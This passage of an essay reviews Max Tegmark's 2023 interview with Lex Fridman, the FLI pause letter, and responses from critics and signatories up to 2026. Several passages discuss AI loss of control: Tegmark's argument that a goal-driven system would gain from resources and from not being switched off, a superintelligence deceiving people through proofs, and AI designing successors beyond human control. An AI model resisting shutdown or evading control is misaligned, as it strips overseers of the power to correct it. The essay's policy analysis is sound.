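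Tegmark contrasted his proposal with antivirus software, which lets a program run unless it finds something suspicious. He wanted computers to run a program only if it came with a valid proof that it was trustworthy. Yudkowsky had objected that a superintelligence could use such a proof to deceive people. Tegmark replied that code would check the proof, so persuasion could not get an invalid one accepted. Even a superintelligence could not prove that there are only finitely many prime numbers, because there are infinitely many. This is a good reply as long as the checker has no bugs.

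A large neural network is harder to prove things about than an ordinary program, since no programmer wrote its rules. Tegmark suggested using AI to discover how to do a task, then using automated tools to turn that knowledge into an ordinary program, which would be easier to verify. Later in 2023, he and the researcher Steve Omohundro proposed proving that an AI's critical behaviour meets formal specifications, which state precisely what it must and must not do. The Decoder reported that they acknowledged the technical obstacles but expected machine learning to make theorem proving easier.

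AI has since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. The harder problem is deciding what it should prove. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The programmer must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

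Sorting needs only those two conditions, but nobody has a complete list for "safe". Researchers can prove that a program never sends data to another computer if they have an accurate description of the machine. To prove that it never manipulates anyone, they would need an exact definition of manipulation and a reliable model of how people respond to what they read. The checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but people still have to work out whether the specification covers everything they care about.

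In the 2025 debate, Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said that America's aviation regulator checks that a plane's parts and procedures meet particular standards, and does not ask the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed and asked for something weaker than mathematical proof. A company would estimate the risks, as aircraft makers estimate the average flying time between failures, and independent experts would decide whether the benefits justified the risks.

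His usual model for this was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has to approve medicines before companies can sell them in America. He told Ball that thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, had caused over 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact it harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States, because the FDA had not approved it, which supports approval before sale better than his version does.

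Drug trials work because researchers can count side effects in a limited group of patients and stop if there are too many. AI researchers could test for many harms in a similar way. Loss of control is different because one failure might leave nobody able to stop the trial.

### Releasing models early

Altman had told Fridman a few weeks earlier that OpenAI should release its models early and often, while they were still fairly weak. Millions of users would then find faults that a small group of testers would miss, and society would have time to adjust. If a lab worked in secret for years and then released something far more capable, everyone would have to adapt at once.

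Ball later argued that someone in 2020 who saw the AI tools of 2025 would probably have predicted ruined elections and no jobs left for software engineers. They would have been wrong, he said, because people adapt to a technology as it spreads.

Tegmark replied that the labs had already taken steps he thought unwise. They had taught AI to write code, connected it to the internet, let it learn to manipulate people, and given outside programs access to it. He cited Stuart Russell's view that nobody should teach AI about human psychology. He said that social media algorithms had already learned to influence people by studying them, and that larger models could become better at it.

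This does not fully answer Altman, who was talking about when to release models rather than what they should be able to do. But the two are connected, because learning from mistakes works as long as the mistakes are small, and a model that can write and run code online can make bigger ones. Tegmark did not object to every release. He said Microsoft's new AI features for writing documents and making spreadsheets would affect the economy but not wipe out humanity.

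Two of the four steps look especially important now, because labs use AI's ability to write code and use other programs to speed up their own research. But none of the four has led to a catastrophe so far, and models without these abilities would have been far less useful. A lab that left them out would probably have lost customers to competitors that included them.

Altman's argument is also a weaker objection to FLI's request than it first appears, because FLI would have let OpenAI keep selling GPT-4 and learning from its users during the six months. A pause of several years would be harder to defend this way, because researchers would eventually run out of useful things to learn from old models.

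Ball argued that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Albergotti had similarly asked Tegmark whether it would be too late by the time there was something to test. Tegmark replied that biologists study dangerous viruses in secure laboratories under close government supervision. When Albergotti objected that a lab leak had killed many people anyway, referring to a disputed theory about Covid-19, Tegmark said this called for stricter rules. Secure testing would at least let researchers learn about a model before the public could use it.

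Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. By November 2026 it had paused some model launches and given outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Its 14-day wait applies to the use of a new model in the company's own research. Early release offers little protection there, because customers cannot find faults in a model that only the lab is using.

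## How critics and supporters responded

Few people published a response to the interview itself. The best-known critics responded to FLI's letter, often before the episode came out. Apart from the forum comments that come first, the reactions below are to the letter unless the episode is named.

### Responses to the episode

One listener posted a detailed summary on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. The listener thought Tegmark's idea of checking proofs that an AI was trustworthy was still too vague to be useful. In the comments, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller praised the phrase "suicide race" as a good answer to Americans who wanted to push ahead for fear of China. Another commenter had heard Miller suggest elsewhere that AI might need a pause of a few centuries, and doubted that anyone could impose one until AI had done some obvious harm. Miller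 replied that he had mainly wanted to remind people how large a change AI could be, and compared it to the evolution of human intelligence.

In a Scanalyst forum thread called *Max Tegmark on Existential Risk and a Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence Training*, one hostile commenter predicted that the moratorium would turn into a government agency and hold back Western research. Another responded to Tegmark's suggestion that reasoning and consciousness both need recurrence, meaning that information loops back through a system, whereas GPT-4's design passes it in one direction. This commenter thought developers could add the loop from outside by storing a model's output and feeding it back in. That was a good guess, since models such as OpenAI's o1, released the following year, reason better by writing out long chains of intermediate steps and building on them before answering.

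These commenters already followed the subject closely, so they are a poor guide to what Fridman's much larger audience thought.

### Altman's answer to Fridman

On 13 April, the day the episode came out, Fridman asked Sam Altman about the letter at an event at MIT. Altman said "there's parts of the thrust that I really agree with" (Business Insider), but complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*, 2023). This complaint was fair, since FLI had not set a measurable threshold.

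Altman also said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. OpenAI was not, and would not for some time, so he called the letter "sort of silly" in that respect, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. He thought FLI had overlooked the safety problems of OpenAI's additions to GPT-4, probably meaning the plugins that let the model search the web and run code. Tegmark had criticised giving AI these abilities in the interview, so the two men agreed about the risk more than Altman's reply to the letter suggests.

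In May, Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI might therefore have joined the pause with little disruption to its main project. But without a public commitment that others could check, its competitors had no reason to slow down too.

At the end of that month, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the statement had even less nuance than the letter he had criticised. The statement also didn't commit OpenAI to anything specific, which probably made it easier to sign.

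### Harms that already exist

In support of its letter, FLI had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of language models. Four of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In it, they blamed the harm from automated systems on the people and companies that use them, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

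Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work FLI had cited, said that AI could make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous without reaching human-level intelligence, because it already influences people's decisions. Tegmark replied that both short-term and long-term risks deserved attention, and that citing researchers did not mean claiming they supported the whole letter. Reuters reported both comments in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

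The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the most detailed case of this kind, in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They argued that each of FLI's fears had a less dramatic version that was already hurting people. For example, FLI worried that machines would flood the world with propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan thought spreading lies was harder than writing them, and they worried more about people trusting inaccurate AI output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles and later found errors in 41 of them. A pause in training would not have helped, because the tool already existed.

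Kapoor and Narayanan also thought that nobody could contain AI the way governments contain nuclear material. A small language model could already run on an ordinary laptop, and developers were gaining more by connecting existing models to other software than by making models bigger. They preferred product safety rules suited to each use, such as search or medicine.

Tegmark had a partial answer to this when Albergotti interviewed him that September. He said the largest models still needed huge data centres visible to satellites, and that only a few companies made the chips, which governments could restrict much as they restrict enriched uranium. But he admitted that smaller, more efficient models made him more worried, and compared them to nuclear bombs that fit in a suitcase. His proposal would therefore work only while the most dangerous systems still needed so much hardware.

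Tegmark (2023) answered the charge that discussing extinction distracts from AI's present problems in a TIME essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published on 25 April, 12 days after the episode. He compared superintelligence to the asteroid in the film *Don't Look Up*, in which scientists cannot get anyone to take their warning seriously. He supported more work on bias, surveillance, job losses and other present problems, but he thought that refusing to discuss extinction because of them was like refusing to discuss a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change.

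The comparison depends on the asteroid being real, which many of his critics doubted. It also does not address the practical worry that lawmakers have limited time and might spend it on the wrong problem. Europe offers some evidence against that worry. The European Parliament passed the AI Act within a year of the letter, and many of the act's rules cover present uses of AI such as hiring and policing. FLI's letter did not stop the law, but it does not deserve much credit for it either, because the EU had been working on it since 2021.

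Kapoor and Narayanan still do not share Tegmark's view. In 2025 they described AI as a "normal" technology, similar to electricity, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard. In 2023 they had warned that a model's exam results are a poor guide to how useful it is at work, and for a while the evidence supported them. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI tested AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture and video game design, and the best agent completed only 2.5% of them. But scores were already rising steadily, and a year later METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up the company's own research. AI may still spread through the economy as gradually as electricity did, but FLI's question about losing jobs to machines looks much less speculative than in 2023.

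### A distant danger, or one too close for six months

About a week before the episode came out, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, discussed the letter online with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Ng thought AGI might take another 30 to 50 years, so a six-month pause would make hardly any difference to safety but would delay useful tools for education and health care. He did not expect the labs to agree to a pause, and thought a law imposing one would be even worse.

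LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. He said that nobody could design a seat belt before there were cars. He also saw no reason for a machine to want to dominate people. He argued that humans have that drive because they are a social species, and that engineers could simply build AI without it.

In TIME, Tegmark quoted Ng's old joke that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He replied that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, had until recently expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. Tegmark thought a machine could be dangerous without a drive to dominate, because a system with almost any open-ended goal would do better if it had more resources and if nobody switched it off.

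Ng's timescale has aged badly, now that some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. LeCun's argument about learning has held up better. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while machines needed vast amounts of data and still could not drive everywhere. Tegmark agreed that current AI was very inefficient. He wrote that Einstein was better at physics than GPT-4 despite learning from much less data, with a brain that ran on 12 watts. LeCun took this inefficiency as a sign that human-level AI was far off, while Tegmark thought it meant that people or AI could still find much better designs, in which case progress could be sudden.

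Mathias Sundin criticised the letter a year later in Quillette. His article, *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024), opens with the objection that being able to imagine something terrible "does not mean it will happen". That is true, and Tegmark's best-known evidence was weaker than he made it sound. He wrote in TIME that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The figure came from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which had asked about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Only about one in six of the researchers it contacted replied, and their typical answer was 10% for one version of the question and 5% for another.

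These numbers are guesses, and nobody has a good way to check them. But Tegmark's argument did not need a risk as high as 10%. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier for two competing labs, a risk of about 1% was enough to make a joint pause worthwhile for both. Sundin's objection would be decisive only if the danger were close to zero, and a failure of imagination is no better evidence for that than these guesses are for a higher risk.

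Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that a six-month pause would be better than none, but he refused to sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he wrote that FLI was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. He wanted governments to shut down large training runs everywhere, and thought that preventing them was worth some risk of nuclear war. Since FLI also saw six months as only a beginning, the disagreement was partly about tactics. A modest request is easier to accept and may lead to a larger one, but it may also lead people to underestimate the problem.

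### Why people signed

Yoshua Bengio was one of the letter's most prominent signatories, but his reasons for signing were less apocalyptic than many critics assumed. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, and had changed his mind because AI was advancing unexpectedly fast. He did not think GPT-4 would become autonomous, and was more worried that people would use such systems to manipulate voters and that a few companies or countries would gain too much power. He gave long-term risks less weight because they were more uncertain.

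Bengio also described the trap that Tegmark called Moloch, without using that name. He wrote that the least cautious companies had gained an advantage since ChatGPT, and he suspected that many people in the industry hoped for rules that applied to everyone. He thought the chance of a pause was slim. "We have to start somewhere," he said at FLI's press conference, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

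Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed mainly because governments move more slowly than technology. He wanted a pause so that "regulation can catch up" (World Economic Forum, *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*). His research centre, CHAI, summarised a newspaper article in which he also argued that governments would have to step in if the companies refused to see the risks (*AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm*, 2023).

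For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked less famous signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, mostly the earliest signatories with public addresses and others connected with MIT, and received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The signatories talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies, concerns that the letter's critics shared.

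Some signatories disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, objected to "almost every line" but valued the letter because technology leaders were saying publicly that AI was too important to leave to the free market. At the other extreme, the software researcher James Koppel thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4.

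The signatories also disagreed about whether public pressure could change the labs' behaviour. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious, which was close to what Tegmark hoped for when he talked to Fridman. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone with a chance to build the first AGI would let a group of researchers get in the way.

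Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course and admitted that their sample was small and biased. Only about a quarter of the people they emailed contributed, and they deliberately approached more people from MIT, where Tegmark works. Still, one would expect people to defend a letter they had signed, so the signatories' open disagreement with it is informative. The 31,810 signatures can't all be counted as votes for a pause or as predictions of disaster.

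### Whether the letter worked

By September 2023 Tegmark considered the letter a great success. He told Albergotti that many people had been anxious about AI but afraid of being called Luddites if they spoke up. His main goal had been "to legitimize this", and since then the Senate had held hearings and politicians had become comfortable asking questions. That goal was more modest than the joint pause he had argued for with Fridman.

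Most of Struckman and Kupiec's interviews took place in April and May, months before Tegmark spoke to Albergotti, and the signatories were already saying that they mainly wanted attention from the public and regulators. This is some evidence against the view that Tegmark lowered his goal after failing to achieve it. But the signatories were describing their own hopes, and FLI had asked for a pause.

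Aguirre (2024), a colleague of Tegmark's at FLI, judged the results more harshly. In *The Pause Letter*, he wrote on the open letter's first anniversary that the companies "have not paused" and, if anything, had sped up. He did welcome new political activity, including an executive order on AI by President Biden and a declaration in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on safety. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. It is also hard to know how much of this activity was due to the letter, because ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject.

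Tegmark thought public opinion was on his side too. He told Albergotti that a recent poll had found two-thirds of Americans in favour of "some kind of pause", but he did not name the pollster or give the question. That phrase could mean anything from a short delay to a permanent ban, so the figure does not show support for FLI's particular request. A poll released with FLI's 2025 statement was clearer. The Center for AI Safety reported that about two-thirds of American adults thought superintelligence should not be created, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. Even so, few people would object to such a condition when agreeing requires nothing of them, and the poll is weaker evidence that they would give up cheaper services or better medicines to enforce it.

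The October 2025 statement was much closer to what Yudkowsky had wanted. The 2023 pause could have ended after six months whether or not anyone had solved the safety problem, while the proposed ban on superintelligence had no fixed end. But FLI no longer objected to every system more powerful than GPT-4, so labs could keep improving their models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, though it is difficult to decide where that point is.

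The signatories were more varied this time. Bengio and Hinton signed, along with the right-wing commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, and Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Dean Ball, who debated Tegmark later that year, complained that FLI had not explained how a ban would work. Scott Alexander, whose essay was the source of Tegmark's term "Moloch", defended the statement because he thought agreeing on a goal could motivate people to work out the details. The 2023 letter had partly done this by starting a debate, but more than two years later the details were still missing.

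Tegmark kept campaigning in 2026, including at a Capitol Hill discussion with Bernie Sanders that spring. In September, FLI welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations to pace and coordinate AI development, but said the situation was urgent and required practical solutions.

In July, employees of several rival AI companies publicly asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" AI, Fortune (2026) reported. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, one of Tegmark's main fears in the interview. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and told Fortune that "they don’t want a pause".
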